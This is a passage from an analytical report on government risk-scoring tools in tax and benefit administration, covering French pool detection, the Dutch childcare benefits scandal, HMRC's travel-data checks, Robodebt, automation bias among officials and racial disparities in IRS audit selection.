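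In 2022 the DGFiP audited 539 firms at random to estimate unpaid VAT, and these audits are the closest thing France has to a comparison group. Inspectors made adjustments in 23.7% of them, against 33.6% of targeted audits. The average random audit brought in €17,592 and the average targeted one €131,700. Most of the benefit of targeting seems to come from finding larger amounts, since it raised the share of audits with adjustments by only ten percentage points but multiplied the average amount by more than seven.

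That comparison covers all targeted audits, not just those selected by data mining. The random sample also came from a few sectors, including medical supplies and household repairs. The DGFiP doesn't plan to repeat the random audits because they bring in too little money. The Cour des comptes objects that the administration is giving up a tool that could improve its lists.

### Looking for swimming pools from the air

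French homeowners who build a pool have to declare it because it raises their property tax. In the Foncier innovant project, software outlines pools and buildings on public aerial photographs and compares them with tax records. An official examines each apparent mismatch, and the tax authority (DGFiP) then asks the owner for information. It bills the owner only if the pool proves to be real and taxable.

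ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud* reports that, according to the union Solidaires Finances Publiques, the early software misidentified between three and four pools in ten during the test phase. A union official said that steep terrain and dense housing on the island of Réunion made the photographs less precise. She also put the shortage of surveyors at nearly 117 posts.

The DGFiP's first experiment covered nine departments in 2022 and found 20,000 undeclared pools. If the union's error rate applied there, officials would have had to review 29,000 to 33,000 flags and reject roughly 9,000 to 13,000. An official can dismiss many of these false positives by looking at a photograph, whereas a wrongly flagged partnership can occupy inspectors for years. The DGFiP said in 2022 that an official would check every anomaly before it contacted owners, so most of these mistakes should not have affected homeowners.

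The 20,000 pools brought in €4.4 million a year in extra tax and €5.7 million for earlier years, or about €220 a year per pool plus €285 in arrears. Feld puts the total slightly higher, at €11.1 million. The forecast of €130 million was for a much wider programme, but it still looks far too high. The nine departments contain nearly 20% of the taxed pools in mainland France, so similar results everywhere would bring in about €22 million a year. The search later covered the rest of the country and found 120,000 undeclared pools, according to The Connexion's *French property tax fraud*. At €220 each, they would bring in about €26 million a year.

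Buildings are harder to classify than pools. A blue rectangle in a garden is usually a pool, but a roof could belong to a taxable outbuilding or to something the owner has already declared under another description. When the DGFiP was preparing to extend the search to buildings, a member of the National Assembly reported that the agency's surveyors were worried about errors and the need for site visits, which would take up some of the time the software is meant to save.

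The revenue figures also leave out owners who declared a pool because they had heard about the photographs, and include some who would have declared theirs later anyway. Because the search began in only nine departments, the DGFiP could estimate both effects by comparing the 2022 growth in declared pools there with the growth elsewhere. It would have to allow for differences between departments, since it didn't choose the nine at random and three of them are on the Mediterranean coast, where people build more pools.

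## How officials use and misuse the flag

In the French search for undeclared pools, an official looks at each mismatch before the administration contacts the owner. Most tax administrations promise some human check, but it protects honest people only if the official can and will disagree with the tool. *Over-reliance* means treating a flag as proof, or reviewing it too lightly to catch its errors. Psychologists call the general tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is disregarding a tool that is right. The audits that Senegalese inspectors never carried out may be an example.

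An administration can roughly tell which mistake its officials make by counting how often they overrule the tool. In the first section's example, 90 of the 150 flags were false, so a reviewer who caught every error would overrule 60% of the flags. If the reviewers overrule only eight, they have left at least 82 honest taxpayers flagged. A low rate of overruling is reassuring only when separate evidence shows that the tool is precise.

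### Why officials go along with a flag

An official with 40 flagged files to clear in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Agreeing with the flag may take two minutes, but disagreeing requires reading the file and writing down why. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on automated tools.

The official also needs to know what to check. If her screen shows that a registry lists the separated father's son as living with his mother, she can ask for a school record. If it shows only a score of 0.93, she has no specific error to look for, and the score may make ordinary gaps in the father's papers seem suspicious.

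Blame can push her further towards agreeing. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the trouble she faces if she clears someone who turns out to be cheating, and *b* the trouble she faces if she confirms a wrong flag. To protect herself, she should confirm the flag whenever

p × B > (1 − p) × b

If *B* is nine times *b*, the official would confirm any flag with more than a 10% chance of being right. If the tool's precision is 40%, she would confirm nearly every flag, although most of the people flagged are honest. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people easily shift responsibility for a decision to an automated system, and that those who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly. But what they have to account for surely matters too, because an official who must justify only her decisions to overrule the tool will find it safest to agree with it.

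Under some procedures, an official doesn't have to decide whether a flag is right. If the citizen has to prove it wrong and doesn't reply, the official can confirm the flag without checking it. The IRS's default audits work much like this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration also pays benefits, through a department called Toeslagen. One benefit covers part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. Toeslagen pays it in advance, before anyone can check the claim, so a parent whose claim is wrong may later have to repay a large sum. From 2011, politicians pressed the department to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

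In 2013 Toeslagen began using a "risk classification model". The best account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application or change with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Every month Toeslagen sent the 100 highest-scoring applications to officials for a manual check.

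The officials could not see which indicators had produced the score. They knew only that the system had picked the case, which by itself suggested a problem. Toeslagen could withhold the payment during the check and usually asked the parent for documents. If the official accepted the documents, the parent received the benefit and any arrears.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of Toeslagen told the data protection authority that not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough by itself to make it high. The tax administration dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, but the model had no indicator for that. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful because a less intrusive method was available,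 and discriminatory because nothing justified treating Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently.

In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it didn't use nationality to select people for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director conceded that the administration's earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. Officials also used nationality outside the model, to look for organised fraud. In 2013, for instance, Toeslagen ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot sudden increases. An employee later deleted the results, so nobody can establish how often officials ran the count or what they did with it.

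The model was probably responsible for only part of the harm, although Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts it near the centre of the affair. At 100 cases a month, it would have sent officials about 7,000 cases by October 2018, or somewhat more if they also checked every score above 0.8, as Toeslagen said they did in principle. Many other parents came under suspicion as a group. A special team looked for childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and officials then stopped payments to the agencies' clients. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined one such case, involving 232 families, and concluded that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh.

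The repayment rules turned small errors into large debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, Toeslagen could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. A proportional rule would reduce her benefit by about 4%, or €417, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence could also lose the right to an affordable payment plan.

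In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned a month later. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and the state has cancelled many of their debts. Assessing the larger claims has taken years.

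In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over the nationality data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the administration should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million Dutch citizens four years later. In *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), Dutch News reported a further €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

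The tax administration is still testing its other selection tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) calls the administration's plan for these tests a solid basis, but repeats serious concerns about whether the administration can justify its selection criteria. The administration plans to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026.

### Child benefit and the flight records

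HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family that moves abroad usually loses the benefit, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families using the passenger records that airlines send to the Home Office, the interior ministry.

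In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airlines record passengers before they travel, so the data can include someone who missed the flight. The Home Office warned that the records could only be a starting point. Experienced HMRC staff therefore checked British payroll data for signs of a continuing job, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the families. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claimants and found 61% of them ineligible.

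When HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025, the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available. It hired temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process. The letter used for travel to most European countries grew from six pages to 14 and contained more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had started.

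By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, each time suspending payment before it heard from the family. One mother lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York with her son, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that an internal document defended the suspensions partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us", which left the checking to families.

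The latest results are in Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee:

| Cases closed by | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

About 61% of the families were therefore entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland the share was 90%, or 744 of 826. Some people there had flown out of Belfast, come home through Dublin and crossed the land border, so the data showed them leaving but never returning.

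The true share of wrong flags could be higher than 61%, because HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply, and many of the 8,600 ineligible cases added in January and February probably fall into this group. Some of those families may still live in Britain. The share could also be lower, because HMRC started to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some who had moved abroad may have kept the benefit.

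HMRC blames the phone confirmations for the worse results after the pilot. The National Audit Office estimates that the ineligible share of all matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed, fell from 54% to 38%. Moving the payroll check can't explain that fall, because the estimate includes the removed matches in both periods, but the longer search period might. The payroll check would have spared families the suspension. After HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check, about 40% of eligible claimants had their payments restored automatically by mid-November.

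HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, apologised and gave people more time to reply. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. It estimates that the enquiries saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year.

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. Families now have a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends their payments. Almost half of the families in the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, so about half of the flags were still wrong. But a false positive now does much less harm, because a family with two children keeps its £44.95 a week while it responds.

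### Debts that no official had checked

HMRC still had officials who could reverse the flags. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system removed human checking from many decisions.

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared each person's yearly income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the figures didn't match, the software could spread the yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging gives an income of A$500 for every fortnight, even those when the student earned nothing, and so creates a debt the student doesn't owe. Staff had previously contacted employers to check, but under Robodebt people had to find their own payslips, sometimes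 from years before. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Michigan began using an automated system, MiDAS, to judge unemployment claims in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies, sent out questionnaires and could record fraud if a claimant didn't answer, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. The state agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from the system's first two years. It reversed 85% of those made by the computer alone and 44% of those in which an official was involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but the 44% reversal rate is a reason not to assume that any human involvement is enough to prevent false findings.

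### What carries over to audits

The Dutch, British, Australian and American cases all concern benefits or debts, and none began as an ordinary tax audit. In an audit, a flag starts an inquiry, and the taxpayer normally keeps the money until the inquiry ends, so a false positive rarely leaves a family without money for food the next week.

That distinction is weaker for the separated father, because the IRS freezes his credit until the audit ends. He is in much the same position as a British family in October 2025, and HMRC's remedy of giving families time to answer before stopping their payments would help him too. The IRS has reason to resist this, since it may be unable to recover a refund it has already paid. Quickly checking other records before freezing the credit would be less risky.

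HMRC's staffing mistake could happen in any audit programme. HMRC tested the travel data in a pilot with experienced staff, then expanded the programme without them. Similarly, if a tax administration loses a third of its inspectors, the error rates it measured earlier may no longer apply. The problem of treating silence as guilt also applies directly to tax audits, at least those done by letter. The problem of all-or-nothing repayments applies less, since an inspector who rejects one receipt usually disallows one deduction, not the whole return.

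### Experiments with officials

Scandals are a poor guide to how often officials defer to a tool, because nobody holds an inquiry when an official rejects a bad flag. Experiments have found less blind deference than one would expect from the scandals.

In three Dutch experiments, participants made a decision about a teacher's job after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the childcare affair became a national scandal, did not find that bias. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If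 so, this effect may fade as officials forget the scandal.

Dutch police officers who tried a mock prediction system in *‘Just like I thought’* also trusted its advice selectively, when it matched their professional judgment. This protects people from a bad flag only when the officer's judgment is better than the tool's. If the officer and the tool are biased in the same way, the officer's review won't catch the error.

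People can reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than this. In a trial with caseworkers from Los Angeles charities, those who worked alone answered 49% of difficult questions about benefits correctly. Suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, but the caseworkers would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

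In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in which child welfare teams in a Colorado county discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county had randomly chosen some teams to receive risk scores from 1 to 20. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. They explained away scores that contradicted their own view, for instance by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

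That isn't necessarily aversion, because even a child with the top score had only a 35% chance of removal from the home within two years. A caseworker with fresh information had good reason to trust that over the score. Staff at the hotline in Pennsylvania also had details of the call that the model lacked. A technical fault there caused the software to show some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval.

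*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is more pessimistic. It argues that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice and can add biases of their own, as American judges have done with risk scores for defendants. The hotline result doesn't refute this, but it suggests that a human check is worth having when the inspector has information the model lacked. A tax inspector can correct a score using a bank statement or a site visit, but without anything beyond the figures the model used, the inspector is mostly guessing whether the score is wrong.

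Officials may also use a score for something its designers didn't intend. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, hoping that they would spend more effort on those at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers believed the predictions and changed their behaviour, but not as intended. Tax inspectors under pressure to close cases might similarly use a good risk score to find cases they could close quickly.

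Less discretion does not always improve work, either. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when an algorithm assigned the work instead of a manager. Suggesting a completion date for each case raised the share by about 4 points. Audit managers decide who handles a case as well as whether a flag is right, though the experiment covers only the first kind of decision.

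### Designing the review

Giving officials the reasons for a flag is the most popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. Explanations had no effect on how far the Dutch police officers trusted the advice. The risk summaries in Senegal led inspectors to begin more audits but not to find significantly more tax. Reasons probably help most when the official can test them. For example, an official can work out which document to request from "the registry lists the boy at his mother's address" but not from "unusual pattern of deductions".

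Another approach is to hide the score. TIGTA found that IRS employees who screen corporate returns from the Line Anomaly Recommender don't see the scores. They presumably still know that the tool picked the return, which may be enough to influence them. An administration could deal with this by mixing unflagged returns into the pile. If reviewers recommend an audit for 70% of the flagged returns and 65% of the others, either the tool is poor or the reviewers find almost any return suspicious. Auditing a random sample from both groups would help to tell which.

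Hiding a good score deprives the reviewer of useful information. She could instead write down her own judgment first, then see the score and explain any change of mind. This takes longer, but it leaves a record of how often the score changed a decision and whether the change was right. It also makes her think more slowly, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links to less automation bias. Early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the same report, so it would make sense to show new staff some of the tool's mistakes in their first week.

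The most direct way to test a review is to plant cases whose answers the administration already knows. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A tax administration could take 50 returns that careful random audits had found correct, remove the names and present them to reviewers as flagged. If the reviewers uphold 15 of the flags, their error rate on honest returns is about 30%, give or take roughly 13 percentage points. Planting returns with known errors as well would show whether reviewers dismiss correct flags too readily. At 12 minutes each, 100 planted files would take 20 hours to review, less than a single 30-hour audit.

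The test is imperfect because inspectors miss some evasion even in random audits, so a few of the "correct" returns won't be correct, and reviewers who recognise a planted file may take more care with it. The administration also has to make sure no letter reaches the real taxpayer. Even so, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and planted cases are a cheap way to get some. HMRC could have included among its planted cases a few families who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. If its temporary staff had suspended their benefit, HMRC would have known about the problem before sending any letters.

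## Who bears the false positives

HMRC's flags were wrong far more often in Northern Ireland than across the whole programme, though HMRC did not intend to single out the region. The Dutch benefits model used nationality directly, but a tool can also concentrate its mistakes on one group without data on who belongs to it. The IRS neither collects data on race nor uses it to choose audits, yet it has audited Black Americans several times as often as everyone else.

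False positives can fall more heavily on some groups because groups differ in ways that affect a score. Non-compliance may be more common in one group, perhaps because more of its members claim a credit with complicated rules. The records for one group may be worse, or its members may be cheaper to audit. The administration also chooses what kind of error to look for, and different groups tend to make different errors.

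### Three measures that can disagree

In the invented example below, two groups each have 1,000 taxpayers. The tool flags 60% of the non-compliant taxpayers in both groups. It also wrongly flags 15% of the compliant taxpayers in group A and 10% in group B, because group A's records are less reliable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant taxpayers | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 60 |
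| False flags | 105 | 90 |
| Audit rate, if inspectors check every flag | 28.5% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 10% |
| Precision | 63% | 40% |

Group A has a higher audit rate and a higher false positive rate, but group B has lower precision, with 60% of its audits ending in no change compared with 37% in A. An administration that looked only at no-change rates might well decide to audit A more, even though an honest person in A is already one and a half times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in B.

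Suppose the administration cleans up A's records and brings A's false positive rate down to 10%. Honest people in the two groups now face the same risk of being flagged, but A's precision rises to 72%, so the gap in precision widens. When base rates differ, a tool with the same detection and false positive rates for both groups can have equal precision only if it never flags an honest person.

Researchers call the standard of equal audit rates *demographic parity*, and the standard of equal detection rates and equal false positive rates *equalised odds*. Even a perfect tool would fail demographic parity here, because it would flag 30% of A and 10% of B.

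### Estimating race from names and addresses

The main evidence on race comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included government economists, studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed.

"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimates the probability that each filer was Black from their first name, surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. The calculation starts with the Black share of the population, about 12%, and adjusts it for each clue. Suppose a first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in that neighbourhood. The odds are then (12 ÷ 88) × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability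 of 77%. The method assumes the clues are independent within each racial group, which isn't strictly true.

The researchers used these probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first method counts the filer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one when averaging audit rates. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black people more often than others with the same names and neighbourhoods. The second method fits a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods face more audits for another reason, such as low income.

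If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers tested the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include race, and found that both held.

The first method gives IRS audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gives a ratio of 4.7. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

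Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, which attracts many audits, but this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the researchers' preferred breakdown. Differences among EITC claimants explain about 70% or more, although other breakdowns put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Among claimants, the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black taxpayers and 1.0% of others. The difference was largest for unmarried men claiming children. According to GAO, Black men in this group faced about 14 times the overall audit rate, and other men about six times.

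### Which money the model looks for

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but this doesn't explain the gap in audit rates.

The researchers then used random audits of EITC claimants to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Some simulations targeted wrongly claimed refundable credits, and others targeted underreported tax of any kind, including tax on hidden income. Each selected 1.45% of claimants, the same share the IRS audited.

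| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

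The last two rows assume perfect foresight, so they show what each goal would produce without prediction errors.

Changing the goal reverses the racial gap because the two goals select different taxpayers. A father who wrongly claims a child can overclaim only up to the maximum credit. A contractor who hides most of a large income may appear poor enough for the EITC while owing far more in unpaid tax. Errors about children were more common on Black claimants' returns, and the researchers suggest this is partly because credit rules fit unmarried families badly. The contractors hiding the most income were disproportionately non-Black.

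Switching from one model to the other would barely affect the number of fruitless audits. There was some underreporting in 89% of the cases selected by the model for credit overclaims and in 90% of those selected by the model for total underreporting. Managers would therefore see almost no sign in the no-change rate that the two models select such different people.

According to *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* (Bryant and Huang, 2023), the study's first version, from January 2023, instead compared a model that looked for any underreporting above $100 with one that looked for large amounts. The first model selected Black claimants for audit at higher rates than other claimants, and the second selected them at lower rates.

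The later version finds that predicting whether there is any error, rather than how large it is, has no consistent effect on the racial gap in audits. It moves audits towards Black claimants in models of total underreporting, but slightly away from them in models of credit overclaims. The type of non-compliance being predicted matters more for the gap than whether the model predicts an error or its size.

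### Missing fathers

Prediction errors also widen the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. When audits are selected to find overclaimed credits, the gap is 1.1 percentage points with perfect foresight and 1.7 points with the model's predictions, which is close to the IRS's actual gap of 2.0 points.

Poor records are a likely reason. The Social Security file that links children to their parents lacked the father's Social Security number for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of other claimants' returns, while the mother's was missing for about 15% of both. The IRS is therefore less able to use the file to confirm that a Black father is related to the child he claims.

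Elzayn and colleagues also compared the IRS's indicator of an ineligible child with the results of random audits. The indicator wrongly flagged about 5% of Black claimants whose children qualified, compared with 3% of other such claimants. It caught 24% of ineligible claims by Black taxpayers and 16% of those by others. The study's rounded figures imply a precision of roughly 64% for Black claimants and 50% for others. As in the invented example, Black claimants whose children qualified were more likely to be flagged, even though flags on Black claimants were correct more often.

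Narrowing the gap may not always reduce accuracy. When the researchers retrained their credit model without six inputs that were strongly associated with race, it performed about as well at the IRS's audit rate, and the gap was substantially smaller. This doesn't prove the IRS could drop the same inputs, because its model is confidential and may work differently.

### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings and did not consider race when selecting returns for audit. By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the general findings in its own research and made initial changes to how it selected EITC cases. It also expected its shift in focus towards high-end tax evasion to reduce the gap.

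The agency's researchers pointed to outdated models and incomplete data on where children live and whom they are related to. GAO reported that the researchers also found Black taxpayers were less likely to answer IRS letters. Since many unanswered audits count as changes, this could steer future audits towards Black taxpayers. IRS officials said that non-response overstated non-compliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others, but GAO warned that the new scoring model, which selected many such cases in its pilot, might still be biased.

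The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations and planned to cut the number of letter audits focused on certain credits. GAO still lists all six as open, but its latest notes date from January 2025, when the IRS expected to finish analysing its selected cases for demographic inequity by September 2025. The notes contain no new estimate of the racial gap, so they don't show whether the changes worked. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

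### Whether there is an error, or how large it is

Whether a model predicts an error or its amount makes a large difference for income, but not for race. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* tested both approaches on random audits from 2010 to 2014, scaled up to the whole country. Each model selected 0.644% of returns, the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million a year. "No change" means an adjustment of $200 or less.

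| Model | What it predicts | Tax found | No-change rate | Inspector cost | Where the audits fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Any error | $6.1bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn | Mostly rising with income |
| Random forest | Any error | $3.1bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn | Lower-middle and middle incomes |
| Gradient boosting | Any error | $4.1bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn | Mainly middle incomes |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.2bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn | Mostly rising with income |
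| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.2bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn | Mostly rising with income |

The first model resembles the IRS's traditional method. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. When the random forest predicted whether there was an error, it almost eliminated fruitless audits, but it also did not select the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers for audit.

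Although misreporting generally rose with income, errors on high-income returns were harder to predict, so a model that selected the returns most likely to contain errors tended not to select them. When the same type of model instead predicted the amount misreported, a large possible error could outweigh the uncertainty.

The change raised revenue by $7.2 billion and increased the number of fruitless audits from about 39,000 to 262,000, which is roughly $32,000 in extra tax for each additional fruitless audit. More of the fruitless audits would fall on people with high incomes, who can usually afford an accountant, though a field audit may take more of their time.

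The researchers also tried adding fairness rules to the random forest that predicts any error. A rule aimed at equal audit rates across income groups reduced revenue to $2.75 billion, and one aimed at equalised odds reduced it to $0.53 billion. The rules also didn't fully achieve the equality they aimed for, because they applied to the model's predictions across all taxpayers, which doesn't guarantee equality among the top 0.644% who were audited.

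A simpler rule, that the audit rate must never fall as income rises, cost only about $50 million in revenue. But predicting the amount misreported produced a similar distribution of audits across incomes and raised more than three times as much revenue.

### Are cheap letters the rational choice?

The IRS has a serious argument for auditing people with low incomes. Bryant and Huang report that former commissioner Charles Rettig called EITC audits the "most efficient use of available IRS examination resources" in 2019. Many of the claims are also wrong. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025.

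Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns for total underreporting would raise the share of business returns among the audits from 3% to 93%. On these figures, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, but find about $4,200 more tax.

Searching for total underreporting instead of credit overclaims is an excellent trade if the IRS can keep the number of audits fixed and pay for the extra hours. If it can't, the case for switching is weaker, because the search for total underreporting yields about $29 per dollar of staff time, compared with about $178 for credit overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term.

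The advantage of the cheap audits depends on how much they cost. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* says that an average EITC audit takes about five hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each audit costs $150 instead of $33, and the return falls to about $40 per dollar.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* found an even stronger result across all incomes. Audits of the top tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The researchers gave each model $125 million of inspector time and ranked returns by expected gain per dollar, similar to the earlier ranking by tax per hour. With this ranking, the random forest that predicts amounts found $21.1 billion, compared with $2.2 billion without accounting for costs. Almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes, and 35% ended in no change.

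The $21.1 billion figure is probably much too high because it combines the cost of ordinary audits, many of which are short letters, with the tax found by random audits that check returns nearly line by line. A letter asking where a child lives, for example, won't uncover the hidden business income that a random audit might find.

Letters are also cheap partly because many people never answer them adequately. The same paper cites a study in which up to 75% of EITC letter audits ended in a finding of non-compliance because the taxpayer didn't reply, the letter couldn't be delivered or the evidence was insufficient. If an eligible father doesn't reply, the IRS records a quick success and he bears the cost of the mistake.

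Boning and colleagues found that extra spending on audits yields more than twice as much in the top tenth of incomes as in the bottom half. That counts against the defence, though less strongly for letter audits. IRS planners also told GAO that a plan designed to protect the most revenue looked much like one designed to finish audits quickly. They may therefore be able to consider who gets audited without giving up much revenue.

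The defence is strongest for an office whose staff can handle only simple letters this year. Cost may also explain part of the racial gap, since claimants with business income are more expensive to audit and less likely to be Black. But cost doesn't justify flags caused by missing records of fathers, since those flags also waste inspectors' time. It also doesn't require the IRS to use letters mainly for questions about children. Elzayn and colleagues suggest checking more business deductions by letter, which the IRS has said it will study. That would make some larger errors cheaper to pursue, though an audit by letter is much less likely to uncover income that a business never recorded.

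## Oversight, law and the taxpayer's remedies

A taxpayer who gets an audit letter sees only his own case and can't tell whether the tool that selected him wrongly flags many people like him. Public audit offices are better placed to find out because they have legal access to a tax administration's internal files. Audit offices in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have found large gaps in those files.

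### What official reviewers have found

In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS could not readily show whether its AI models were improving its audits. The agency had tested the models before launch but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they outperformed the methods they replaced. Its AI Assurance Team had reviewed three of them between August and November 2024, so a model could go through internal review without the IRS establishing whether it was an improvement. By then the IRS had awarded contracts worth $7.9 million for the two models for individual returns and spent $3.9 million on contracts for the Line Anomaly Recommender.

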